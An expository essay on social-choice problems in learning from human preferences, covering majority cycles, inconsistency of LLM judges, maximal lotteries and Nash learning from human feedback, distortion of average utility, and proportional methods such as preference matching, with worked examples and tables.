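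If five people rank four images at random, their majorities contain a cycle 21.0% of the time. In TASTE, the rate was no higher than this on any of the nine criteria. This is weak evidence about how common cycles are. With 80 prompts, chance alone would move the rate by about 4.6 percentage points in either direction, so a rate slightly below 21.0% would not show that the designers' rankings produced fewer cycles than random ones. On every criterion, however, at least two of the paper's three measures (agreement between rankings, the size of majorities and the frequency of cycles) ruled out random ranking.

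The designers nevertheless agreed only modestly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.19 for their rankings by overall preference. On all nine criteria, they agreed about as much as people did in datasets of preferences for sushi and films, and much less than people did in a dataset about the quality of photographic images. People might agree more than the designers did when judging the accuracy of a text, but might not when judging its style.

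A larger count of cycles may be possible with the 2,710 Habermas Machine elections, which Nasipuri and colleagues used to test reward fitting. In each election, five people ranked four statements, so random rankings would again produce cycles 21.0% of the time. With this many elections, chance would move the rate by only about 0.8 percentage points. A language model wrote the statements, so the result would also be closer to the case that matters for RLHF.

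### Cycles within a single judge

A majority cycle can occur even when every labeller is consistent, but a cycle within one labeller's choices is an inconsistency. In TASTE, each designer's choices for a prompt always formed a ranking, perhaps partly because the designers kept comparing images until they had settled on one. Language models that act as judges are less consistent.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked a language model to compare three other models' responses to the same instruction. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to a baseline model's. Because judges often favour a response for its position in the prompt, they presented each pair in both orders, ran each order twice and averaged the results. They then counted the instructions on which the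 judge's three preferences were inconsistent.

| Models whose responses the judge compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps in quality between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, the other two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar, one clearly worst | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when the three models were similar, as one would expect if small errors matter most in close comparisons. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of cycles hardly depended on the models and was not far from the 25% that coin tosses would give. Xu and colleagues suggest that this judge couldn't tell the responses apart, so biases such as favouring a response for its position determined its choices.

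These percentages don't measure how large each inconsistency is. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, it counts as inconsistent whether it prefers A to C with probability 0.49 or 0. A second measure therefore uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict each preference from the other two and calculates how far the judge's actual preference is from the prediction. GPT-3.5-Turbo was roughly twice as inconsistent as GPT-4-Turbo by this measure too.

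When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle in average win rates. Some cycles appeared when they ran each comparison only once, with the responses in random order. Averaging over instructions can therefore give a consistent ranking of models even if the judge is inconsistent on some prompts. But the judgements on those prompts remain inconsistent, and a developer would use them to train a reward model.

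Changing the judge's prompt may not help much. *ELSPR* (2025), which proposes a way to remove inconsistent preferences from a judge's training data, cites earlier tests in which six prompt templates brought only limited improvement. Xu and colleagues tested judges from 2023, and the stronger one was much more consistent, so their rates of inconsistency are probably a poor guide to the judges developers use now.

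If a developer uses one model as the only labeller, any cycle in its preferences counts as a majority cycle, even though no labellers disagreed. Running the model 67 times can reduce random variation in its answers, but it doesn't solve the problem of small panels, because the runs are not 67 independent labellers. If the model prefers a response that most people would reject, it will usually prefer that response again when rerun.

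## Choosing responses directly from the defeats

A reward puts all the responses in a single order, even when the majorities form a cycle. A fitted reward can also place a Condorcet winner second, as it does with B in the five-labeller example. A developer can avoid both problems by using the pairwise proportions directly to choose responses. One way is to treat the choice as a two-player game.

### The margin game

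Each player picks a response to the same prompt without seeing the other's choice. If the first player picks y and the second picks y', the first gains the margin of y over y' and the second loses the same amount. In the five-labeller example, a player who picks B against A gains 0.2, and a player who picks C against A loses 1. If both pick the same response, neither gains anything.

Players can also choose at random. A lottery π picks each response y with probability π(y), and its expected margin against y' is the sum of π(y) times the margin of y over y'. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every response is at least zero. No other lottery can beat it, because its expected margin against another lottery is an average of its expected margins against the responses in that lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras (1965) and Peter Fishburn (1984).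 A language model is a lottery because it writes each possible response to a prompt with some probability.

A Condorcet winner may not exist, but a maximal lottery always does. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) derives this from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, which guarantees that such a game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of lotteries from which neither player can gain by switching. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage at equilibrium, and the equilibrium lotteries are exactly the maximal ones.

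### When the equilibrium is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that, when there are no ties, always picking one response is an equilibrium strategy if and only if that response is the Condorcet winner. The equilibrium is then unique.

Suppose that always picking y* is an equilibrium strategy. Then the margin of y* against every other response must be at least zero, since otherwise the opponent could pick a response that defeats it. There are no ties, so each of these margins is positive and y* is the Condorcet winner.

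Now suppose that y* is the Condorcet winner. No response has a positive margin against y*, so the lottery that always picks y* is maximal. Any other lottery gives some probability to responses that y* defeats, so y* has a positive expected margin against that lottery, which is therefore not maximal.

In the five-labeller example, the game selects B with certainty, although the fitted rewards rank A first. A's 5-to-0 win over C doesn't help it, because A still loses to B. Removing C, or adding the slightly worse copy B′, doesn't change the result, because B is still the Condorcet winner. If the proportions fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, the response with the highest reward is the Condorcet winner, so both approaches select it.

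Ties can produce several equilibria. If y1 and y2 tie and each defeats y3, every lottery over y1 and y2 is maximal.

### A cycle with unequal majorities

Without a Condorcet winner, the sizes of the majorities start to matter. Suppose twenty labellers rank three responses as follows.

| Labellers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | y1 | y2 | y3 |
| 8 | y2 | y3 | y1 |
| 6 | y3 | y1 | y2 |
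| 1 | y1 | y3 | y2 |

Then 60% prefer y1 to y2, 65% prefer y2 to y3, and 70% prefer y3 to y1. The margins are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the defeats form a cycle.

A maximal lottery has an expected margin of exactly zero against every response it uses. Its margin against itself is zero, and this is an average of its margins against those responses, none of which is negative. Here the lottery must use all three responses. If it used only two, one would defeat the other, and the opponent could win by always picking the stronger of the two. The three conditions are:

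- Against y1: 0.4 π(y3) − 0.2 π(y2) = 0
- Against y2: 0.2 π(y1) − 0.3 π(y3) = 0
- Against y3: 0.3 π(y2) − 0.4 π(y1) = 0

The probabilities must add up to 1, so they are 1/3 for y1, 4/9 for y2 and 2/9 for y3. Each is proportional to the margin between the other two responses. Although y3 has the largest win in the cycle, it gets the smallest probability. When the opponent picks y1, the lottery loses if it draws y2 and gains if it draws y3. Because y3's margin over y1 is twice y1's margin over y2, the gains and losses balance when y3 has half the probability of y2.

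The Borda scores are 0.9 for y1 and 1.05 for both y2 and y3, so fitting a reward ranks y2 and y3 joint highest and y1 lowest. The lottery instead gives y1 more probability than y3. Its probabilities also differ from the shares of labellers who rank each response first (30%, 40% and 30%), though they may not need to match.

The game can also use defeats alone, so that a player gains 1 for picking the winner of a pair, whatever the size of its majority. The three conditions then contain only ones and zeros, and each response gets a probability of one third. Using the log-odds of each pair as the payoff gives nearly the same result as using the margin.

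| Payoff | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 33.3% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Log-odds | 33.1% | 45.3% | 21.7% |
| Defeats only | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Fishburn classified voting rules by the information they need. C1 rules need only the majority relation, and C2 rules also need the sizes of the majorities. The defeats-only game and ranking by Copeland score are C1 rules. A reward fitted to majority labels reproduces the Copeland ranking. The margin game and the Borda score are C2 rules.

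Under a C1 rule, a large change in opinion can leave the probabilities unchanged, while a small change that reverses a defeat can shift them sharply. Suppose support for y1 over y2 falls from 60% to 51%. In the margin game, y3's probability falls from 22% to 3% and y2's rises to 56%, while the defeats-only game still gives each response a third. If support falls below 50%, y2 becomes the Condorcet winner and both games give it probability 1. The probabilities in the margin game therefore jump too, though by less.

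This jump matters when labels are scarce. If a separate random panel of five labellers judges each pair in this population, the recorded majorities form a cycle only about 45% of the time. Otherwise one response wins both its comparisons, and the game chooses it with certainty, even though the population has no Condorcet winner.

### What the lottery excludes

A maximal lottery gives no probability to any response outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all defeat everything outside it. Liu and colleagues prove this as Theorem 3.6. Suppose a lottery π sometimes picks responses outside the set. If it never picks a member, any member beats it. Otherwise, let π′ be the lottery that keeps only the members and scales up their probabilities in proportion. Then π′ breaks even against the members in π, because their relative probabilities are the same in both lotteries, and wins every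 comparison with the responses outside the set. So π′ beats π, and π isn't maximal.

The lottery can also leave out members of the Smith set. In an example from Liu and colleagues, every majority is two-thirds. The responses y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle, and y4 defeats y1 but loses to y2 and y3. All four belong to the Smith set, but the only maximal lottery picks y1, y2 and y3 with probability one-third each and never picks y4.

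One objection is that a Condorcet winner is unlikely to exist among all the texts a model could write. Maura-Rivero and colleagues respond by appealing to the Smith set. They imagine a request to summarise the French Revolution, with a set of good summaries that majorities prefer to everything else, and they consider any output from this set adequate. This argument depends on the set being small. Liu and colleagues note that in some random models of majorities, the probability that a single cycle contains every response approaches one as the number of responses grows. They see this as a chance to preserve every preference, but it also means that the Smith set would contain every response, so choosing from it would rule nothing out.

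A further argument for maximal lotteries concerns Arrow's theorem. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt, who let each person have preferences over lotteries instead of only over single options. Under certain assumptions about those preferences, only one rule satisfies versions of independence, unanimity and equal treatment of voters, and its top choice is the maximal lottery. But developers ask labellers to compare only single responses, so they can't tell from their data whether labellers' preferences over lotteries meet the assumptions.

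### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program quickly finds the maximal lottery for a short list of responses. A language model can write far too many responses to list, so Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains the model towards the equilibrium in three steps.

1. The developer trains a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and estimates P(y ≻ y'). As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the developer looks for the model under which the observed comparisons are most probable, as in reward fitting.
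2. The language model and an opponent respond to the same prompt. The preference model estimates how likely a labeller is to prefer the language model's response, and training makes winning responses more probable. The opponent can be a second language model or a copy of the first.
3. The developer repeats this as both players improve, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the one from the first stage of RLHF.

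The objective uses proportions instead of margins, but this doesn't affect the equilibrium, because the margin is 2P(y ≻ y') − 1.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this objective gives the maximal lottery if each tie counts as half a vote for each side. It also does so if labellers who see no difference choose at random. If ties are dropped, a Condorcet winner still wins, but the probabilities in a cycle can change because the margins change size.

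Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a version that needs only one language model. In each round, the model writes several responses. The reward for each is the estimated proportion of labellers who prefer it to each of the others, averaged over those comparisons. On average, this reward equals the weighted Borda score from reward fitting, but training recalculates it whenever the model changes.

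In the five-labeller example, training may favour A at first, but it shifts towards B once C falls below a fifth of the model's responses. A reward model fitted once at the start would keep favouring A.

When the defeats form a cycle, the model may never settle. As it writes more y1, the reward rises for y3, then for y2 as y3 becomes common, and then for y1 again. Each version can win most comparisons with the previous one without any overall progress. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that, if the updates are exact, the average of the models from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. A developer who keeps only the last model may therefore not get the equilibrium.

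### What the penalty does to the guarantees

The theorems about Condorcet winners and Smith sets apply to the game without a penalty, and Liu and colleagues accordingly study the case where the penalty approaches zero. With a penalty of strength τ, each player's payoff is its probability of winning minus τ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, in which

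π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and P(y ≻ π) is the average proportion of labellers who prefer y to a response drawn from π. The formula is the same as in reward-based training, except that the reward is replaced by this win rate, which depends on the policy.

Solving it numerically for the five-labeller example, with a reference model that writes all three responses equally often, gives these probabilities:

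| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.01 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

If τ is above about 0.43, the model writes A more often than B, so even the order of their probabilities no longer follows the majority. With any positive τ, C keeps some probability although both other responses defeat it. A response that the reference model never writes stays at zero probability, even if it is the Condorcet winner.

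The guarantees need a small penalty τ, but a small τ can also make the equilibrium much harder to learn. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the difficulty of learning in standard iterative NLHF can grow exponentially with 1/τ, because the model doesn't try enough different responses. The paper proposes a second policy that deliberately explores.

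### An experiment with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model that had not been instruction-tuned. They asked it for its favourite colour among red, blue and green. For each training set, they drew 2,048 comparisons from an artificial population, picking two colours and one person at random each time. They trained one copy of the model using standard RLHF with a reward model and another using SPO, with no penalty in either case for diverging from the original model.

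| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Five-labeller example | red, nearly always | blue, nearly always |
| The same people without green | blue, nearly always | blue, nearly always |
| Three-labeller Condorcet paradox | green, always | each colour about a third of the time |

Red, blue and green correspond to responses A, B and C in the running example, so all the results match the theory, including RLHF's arbitrary choice of green in the cycle.

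The experiment tests only part of NLHF. For SPO, the researchers looked up the proportions in the dataset instead of training a network to estimate them. Each pair had about 680 comparisons, which is enough to identify a 60% majority correctly almost every time. They also made a tenth of each SPO batch a uniform sample of the three colours, so the model kept trying all three. With real text, a developer has neither a complete table of proportions nor a complete list of possible responses. The cycle had equal majorities, so the defeats-only game would have given the same result. A cycle with majorities of 60%, 65% and 70% would have shown whether training also follows the margins.

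### When the estimated proportions are wrong

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask how accurate the proportions have to be. They assume no ties and replace P(y ≻ y') in the game with Ψ(P(y ≻ y')), where Ψ can be almost any function. Ψ can represent a deliberate change of payoff, such as log-odds, or the errors of a preference model.

By their Theorem 3.1, the game always chooses a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above 1/2 and strictly below it for every t below 1/2. A preference model can therefore get the size of every majority wrong without changing the result, as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in each pair and assigns exactly 0.5 to a response compared with itself.

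Staying within the Smith set requires more. If Ψ is continuous at 1/2, Theorem 4.2 adds the condition

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2)

For a preference model, this means its estimates for the two orders of a pair must add up to 1. A network that reads two responses in sequence may not satisfy this, and Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee it.

Training can choose a response that every other response defeats, even when the preference model gets the direction of every defeat right. Suppose y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle with majorities of two-thirds, and each defeats y4 with 55%. The preference model estimates the comparisons with y4 correctly, but for each pair in the cycle it estimates 0.6 for the winner and only 0.2 for the loser. The game's solution is then always to pick y4, which guarantees a payoff of at least 0.45. An opponent who mixes y1, y2 and y3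 equally holds each of those three to (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.43.

Averaging the model's estimates from the two orders fixes this. For a pair in the cycle, the two estimates of the preference for the winner are 0.6 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which average to 0.7. With 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.6 and 0.2, the game's solution again gives y1, y2 and y3 equal probability and y4 none.

The defeats-only game isn't continuous at 1/2, so Theorem 4.2 doesn't cover it, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it stays within the Smith set. The log-odds game also stays within the Smith set. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds are differences between rewards, so the best choice is the response with the highest reward, whatever the opponent does. The log-odds game therefore extends reward-based training to proportions that no reward can reproduce.

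These results allow for errors in the size of a majority but not in its direction. Panels of five often get the direction of a close majority wrong. A preference model might do better by learning from similar prompts, but the theorems can't show whether it does.

### Comparisons with reward-based training

Munos and colleagues compared NLHF with RLHF on text summarisation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* reports that one version of NLHF won 59.8% of its comparisons with the same model trained by RLHF. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that the judge was another language model, PaLM 2, and that the preference models agreed with human ratings more often than the reward models did.

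A direct contest of this kind suits NLHF, because an exact equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy. In a tournament among several models, the model with the highest average win rate does best, so the RLHF model could rank higher even if the NLHF model beats it directly.

Tsai and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison from 2026, although they ran their experiments in 2024. They reimplemented the practical version of Rosset and colleagues' direct Nash optimisation (DNO). In each of three rounds, the language model writes five responses to a prompt, and GPT-4o writes a sixth and scores all six from 0 to 6. They pair each response that scores at least 5 with responses that score at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough when the language model's response beats GPT-4o's. The language model then trains on these pairs with DPO.

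The table gives win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the length of the responses.

| Starting model | Before training | DPO on a fixed dataset | DNO after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 37.0% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 6.8% | 7.1% | 18.4% |

DNO clearly did better than DPO here, but the game may not have contributed. GPT-4o gives each response a single score, so the pairs from one prompt can't form a cycle. DNO also used fresh responses in each round and added GPT-4o's responses, which the fixed dataset lacked. In separate runs with Llama, leaving out GPT-4o's responses, leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, or using only pairs that GPT-4o's response won lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical method.

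The measurements have weaknesses too. GPT-4o supplied the training scores and was both the judge and the opponent. Each result comes from a single training run, and responses grew much longer, to more than five times their original length for Mistral. The study has no baseline that trains a separate reward model and then applies reinforcement learning. Its versions of two other methods, online DPO and SPPO, scored below the starting Llama model, and the researchers draw no conclusions from them.

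A benchmark with one fixed opponent also cannot test what the equilibrium is supposed to achieve. If the opponent in the five-labeller example always wrote C, A would win every comparison and B would win only 60%. The policy that beats that opponent most often scores best, even if a majority of labellers prefers something else.

Nan and colleagues report consistent improvements over both RLHF and NLHF baselines with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several benchmarks. This supports their exploration method, but it doesn't show that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the method beat both kinds of baseline. Tsai and colleagues cite two earlier results from models of similar size. INPO, a Nash method with a real pairwise preference model, reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and SimPO, which assumes a Bradley-Terry reward, reached 44.7%. The two started from different models, so their scores don't show which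 method is better.

The models in these experiments have at most about eight billion parameters. None of the comparisons on real text isolates prompts where labellers' majorities form a cycle or where the Condorcet winner has a lower Borda score than another response. On other prompts, there is no theoretical reason to expect a large difference between the two kinds of model. A better test would collect many labels on every pair among a few responses to each prompt, train both kinds of model on the same data, and use new labellers to compare them on the prompts where either of these conditions holds.

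### Cost and random answers

NLHF is harder to train than RLHF because, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, the developer has to find the best policy against the worst opponent instead of simply minimising a loss. Self-play avoids training a second language model, but judging every pair still takes more work than scoring every response, and averaging over both orders of each pair doubles the number of judgements. Tsai and colleagues avoided this extra work by asking GPT-4o for one score per response, but this meant they could not record a cycle.

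It takes less compute to leave the language model unchanged and use the game only to choose among its responses. The model could generate five candidates, a preference model could estimate the ten pairwise proportions, and a linear program could find the maximal lottery. This guarantees only that, according to the estimated proportions, none of the five candidates beats the lottery on average.

Another objection is that users shouldn't get answers by lottery. Two people who ask the same question could receive different responses, as could one person who asks it on different days. Language models already vary like this when they sample their output, and when there is a Condorcet winner, the game adds no randomness. A developer who wants consistency could also draw one response for each prompt and reuse it.

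In the cycle of 60%, 65% and 70% majorities, whichever single response the model always gives, most labellers prefer some other response. If it always wrote y2, for example, 60% would prefer y1. The lottery avoids this only before the draw. At that point, for any fixed alternative, a randomly chosen labeller is at least as likely to prefer the lottery's response as the alternative. If the lottery then draws y2, the same 60% would still prefer y1.

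Whether a random choice is acceptable depends on why the majorities form a cycle. If the responses are three reasonable ways to plan a holiday, choosing at random treats the labellers' conflicting tastes fairly. If they are three answers to a medical question, at most one may be correct, and a cycle is a reason to consult an expert instead. A developer can't tell from the proportions alone which kind of question it is.

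## Strength of preference and minorities

A vote for y counts the same whether the labeller barely prefers y or finds the alternative harmful. Suppose one could measure how much each of 100 labellers benefits from two responses, on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Labellers | Benefit from y | Benefit from y' |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 49 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total for all 100 | 35.5 | 69.6 |

If everyone votes for the response that benefits them more, y defeats y' by 51 to 49, although y' provides almost twice the total benefit. Choosing y over y' gives each of 51 people 0.1 more benefit, or 5.1 in total, and each of the other 49 people 0.8 less, or 39.2 in total.

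Fitting a reward or solving the margin game doesn't help, because with two responses both methods use only the 51-to-49 split. The fitted reward puts y ahead by log(51/49), or 0.04, and the game's solution is to choose y every time. Asking labellers for scores could help. On the HelpSteer3-Preference scale, the 51 might give y the smallest score in its favour, 1, and the 49 might give y' the largest, 3. The average would then favour y' by 0.96.

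### What a 60% majority can mean

The gap between two Bradley-Terry rewards is another way of writing the proportion of choices that favour one response, not a measure of how strongly people prefer it. A 60% majority for y always gives a gap of about 0.41, whether everyone leans slightly towards y and chooses it 60% of the time, or 60% of people always choose y and the other 40% always choose y'.

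In the first population, y is slightly better for everyone, while in the second it is worse for 40% of people, and the comparisons don't show how much worse. The data look the same if each labeller answers once, but a developer could tell the populations apart by asking each labeller twice. If a labeller's two answers are independent, they agree 52% of the time in the first population and always in the second.

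### How much average benefit a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this missing information can cost. They give each person a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the person chooses y over y' with probability

σ(κ(u(y) − u(y')))

The number κ (β in their paper) is the same for everyone, and a larger κ means less noisy choices. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average utility. The results below assume unlimited comparisons, but each person may supply only one.

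Noise helps here, because people who care less choose less consistently. With κ = 10, the 51 labellers in the first example choose y only 73% of the time, while the other 49 almost always choose y'. So y gets 37% of the choices, and y' wins. Once κ exceeds about 39, the 51 choose y consistently enough for it to win again.

Noise in the comparisons doesn't always reveal enough about strength of preference for the response with the higher average utility to win. With κ still at 10, suppose 69% of people value y at 0.1 and y' at 0, while 31% value y' at 1 and y at 0. Then y defeats y' with 50.4% of the comparisons, although its average utility is 0.069 and that of y' is 0.31, about 4.5 times as high.

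No method can avoid such losses in every population. Suppose there are 100 responses. About 31.6% of people value one of them at 1 and the others at 0, and everyone else values that one at 0 and the others at 0.1. Every pair then splits evenly, so the proportions don't show which response is the valuable one. Any lottery gives some response a probability of at most 1%, and that response could be the valuable one. The loss is then again a factor of about 4.5.

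Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(κ/2) × (1 + exp(−κ))/(1 − exp(−κ))

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Smallest possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

NLHF, which trains a model towards the maximal lottery, achieves this minimum. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a short proof. Let f(d) = 2σ(κd) − 1, which is a person's expected margin for a response whose utility is higher by d. For a gap d between 0 and 1, the curve f(d) lies above the line f(1)d and below the line (κ/2)d. It follows that for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

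f(u − v) ≤ (κ/2)u − f(1)v

If u is at least v, the upper line gives f(u − v) ≤ (κ/2)(u − v), which is at most (κ/2)u − f(1)v because f(1) is smaller than κ/2. If u is less than v, the lower line gives f(u − v) ≤ f(1)(u − v), which is at most (κ/2)u − f(1)v for the same reason.

Now let u be a person's utility for a response drawn from the maximal lottery and v their utility for the best response. When we average over everyone, the left side becomes the lottery's expected margin against the best response, which is never negative. The best response's average utility is therefore at most κ/(2f(1)) times the lottery's, and this factor equals the minimum in the formula.

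Reward-based training does worse than NLHF. Gölz and colleagues show that with no limit on how far the trained model can move from the reference model, the distortion of reward-based training is at least about κ for large κ, and at most a constant times κ². With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with κ. If the developer draws correlated responses for each pair, the distortion can be unlimited even for a fixed κ. NLHF keeps the same guarantee in all these cases.

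A popular third response shows one way this can happen. Let κ be 10 again.

| Share of people | Utility of y1 | Utility of y2 | Utility of y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The average utility is 0.30 for y2 and 0.04 for y1, and y2 defeats y1, winning 70% of their comparisons. But y1 wins 29% of its comparisons with y3, while y2 wins only 20%. The larger group much prefers y2 to y1, but this hardly affects the comparisons with y3, because that group almost always picks y3 over either of them. If y3 makes up four-fifths of the responses in the data and the other two split the rest equally, the fitted reward ranks y1 above y2. If the reference model also almost never writes y3, so that the trained model can't write it often either, reward-based training moves towards y1 and loses a factor of about 7.5 in average utility.

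These bounds describe worst cases, so they don't show how much utility a typical model loses. They also depend on the noise. In earlier work without noise, even the best randomised methods could lose utility by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

### Equal proportions and different first choices

A table of proportions also leaves out which labellers agree with each other. If one labeller ranks three responses a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, they split evenly on every pair. So do two labellers with the rankings b, a, c and c, a, b. In the first profile, the first choices are a and c, and b is both labellers' second choice. In the second, a and b are swapped. Any method that uses only the proportions must treat the two profiles alike.

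Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example without ties.

| Profile | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a, b, c | b, a, c | c, a, b |
| Second | a, b, c | a, b, c | c, b, a |

In both profiles, a defeats b and c, and b defeats c, each with a proportion of 2/3. In the first profile, the three labellers have different favourites, and each is on the winning side at least once. In the second, two labellers share the same ranking and the third has the reverse, so this minority loses every vote. A developer could tell the profiles apart from the labellers' full rankings, but not after splitting the rankings into anonymous pairs.

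### Preference matching

If 60% of labellers prefer y to y', a policy that follows the majority never writes y'. Xiao and colleagues propose instead that the policy write y 60% of the time and y' 40% of the time, which they call preference matching. A maximal lottery can also mix responses, but it mixes them so that no alternative beats it, and here it would always choose y.

With more than two responses, preference matching requires the probabilities of any two responses to have the same ratio as their votes against each other. If y1 beats y2 by 3 to 2, the model must write y1 one and a half times as often as y2. Xiao and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist exactly when a Bradley-Terry reward r reproduces the vote proportions. Each response y then has probability proportional to exp(r(y)).

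Reward fitting recovers these rewards, but the last stage of RLHF usually changes the probabilities. If the penalty strength is 1 and the first-stage model writes both responses equally often, a 60/40 vote leads the final model to write the two responses in a 60/40 ratio. If the penalty strength is 0.1, the model writes y, the majority's choice, about 98% of the time.

One argument for sharing is that the preferences of the 40% still affect the output. Kim and colleagues add that majority-based methods are unstable near a tie, since a drop in a response's support from 50.1% to 49.9% can replace it entirely with the other. With preference matching, the same drop reduces the response's share of the output by 0.2 percentage points.

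Preference matching serves a minority poorly because it picks the response at random. Suppose 60% of people prefer y, and everyone gets a benefit of 1 from their preferred response and 0 from the other. Always writing y satisfies 60% of people. Matching, which writes y 60% of the time, satisfies only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average, because it often gives people in both groups the response they don't prefer. If the 60% instead means that everyone leans slightly towards y, there is no minority to protect, and matching gives everyone the worse response 40% of the time.

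### The group version and its uniqueness

Most profiles don't fit a Bradley-Terry model, so Xiao and colleagues also define a group version. They divide the labellers into groups so that each group's proportions fit such a model, find the matching probabilities for each group, and average them, weighted by group size. A suitable division always exists, because each labeller can form a separate group. A single labeller's ranking gives proportions of 0 and 1, so the paper takes a limit in which that labeller's first choice gets a probability of 1.

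Their Theorem 4.7 claims that every suitable division leads to the same probabilities. The profile with the rankings a, b, c and c, b, a is a counterexample:

| Division | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labellers in one group | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Each labeller in a separate group | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The labellers as a whole tie on every pair, so equal rewards reproduce their proportions. The proof assumes that a group's matching probabilities are the average of its members', which is false here. The paper calls a profile "BT-embeddable" if some reward reproduces its pairwise proportions. This condition is too weak to rule out the first division.

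The theorem would hold under a stricter definition that required each group's full rankings to follow the Luce model, in which a response comes first with probability proportional to its weight. A response's matching probability would then equal the share of the group that ranks it first, and averaging over groups would give its share of first choices among all labellers, however they were divided into groups. The two labellers above couldn't form one group, because with equal weights all six rankings would have to be equally common.

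With this repair, the target for each response is the share of labellers who rank it first. Xiao and colleagues already suggest this share as an approximation. In the five-labeller example, A would get 40%, B 60% and C 0%, compared with 51%, 38% and 11% under reward-based training with a penalty strength of 1.

### Population-proportional alignment

No method can calculate the shares of first choices from pairwise proportions alone, because different shares can produce the same table. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit for each response. Anyone who ranks y first also prefers y to every other response, so the share of such people can't exceed the lowest of y's pairwise proportions, which they write as u(y). Their method, population-proportional alignment, gives each response a probability proportional to this limit:

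π(y) = u(y) / (the sum of u over all responses)

In the five-labeller example, the lowest proportions are 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the method gives each response exactly its share of first choices. In general, every response gets at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the lowest proportions. For the two profiles with proportions of 2/3, the lowest proportions are 2/3 for a and 1/3 each for b and c, so a gets half the probability and b and c get a quarter each. Every response gets at least three-quarters of its share of first choices in either profile.

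This guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows. If all n responses tie on every pair, a method must give at least one of them a probability of 1/n or less, but half the labellers might rank that response first and the other half last. So no method that uses only the pairwise proportions can guarantee every response more than 2/n of the share of labellers who rank it first. With nine responses, 2/n is about 22%.

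A model cannot both share probability in proportion to labellers' preferences and always write a Condorcet winner. If labellers split 60/40 between two responses, proportional sharing gives the minority's choice some probability, but always writing the Condorcet winner gives it none. Proportional sharing can even rank responses differently from the pairwise majorities.

| Share of labellers | First | Second | Third |
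|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | y1 | y2 | y3 |
| 10% | y2 | y3 | y1 |
| 30% | y3 | y1 | y2 |
| 30% | y3 | y2 | y1 |

The majorities rank these responses y3, y1, y2. But only 30% of labellers prefer y1 to y3, while y2's lowest proportion is 40%, so the method produces y2 more often (31% of the time) than y1 (23%). This particular failure doesn't help a minority, since three times as many labellers rank y1 first as rank y2 first. It happens because a response's lowest proportion is only an upper limit on the proportion of labellers who rank it first.

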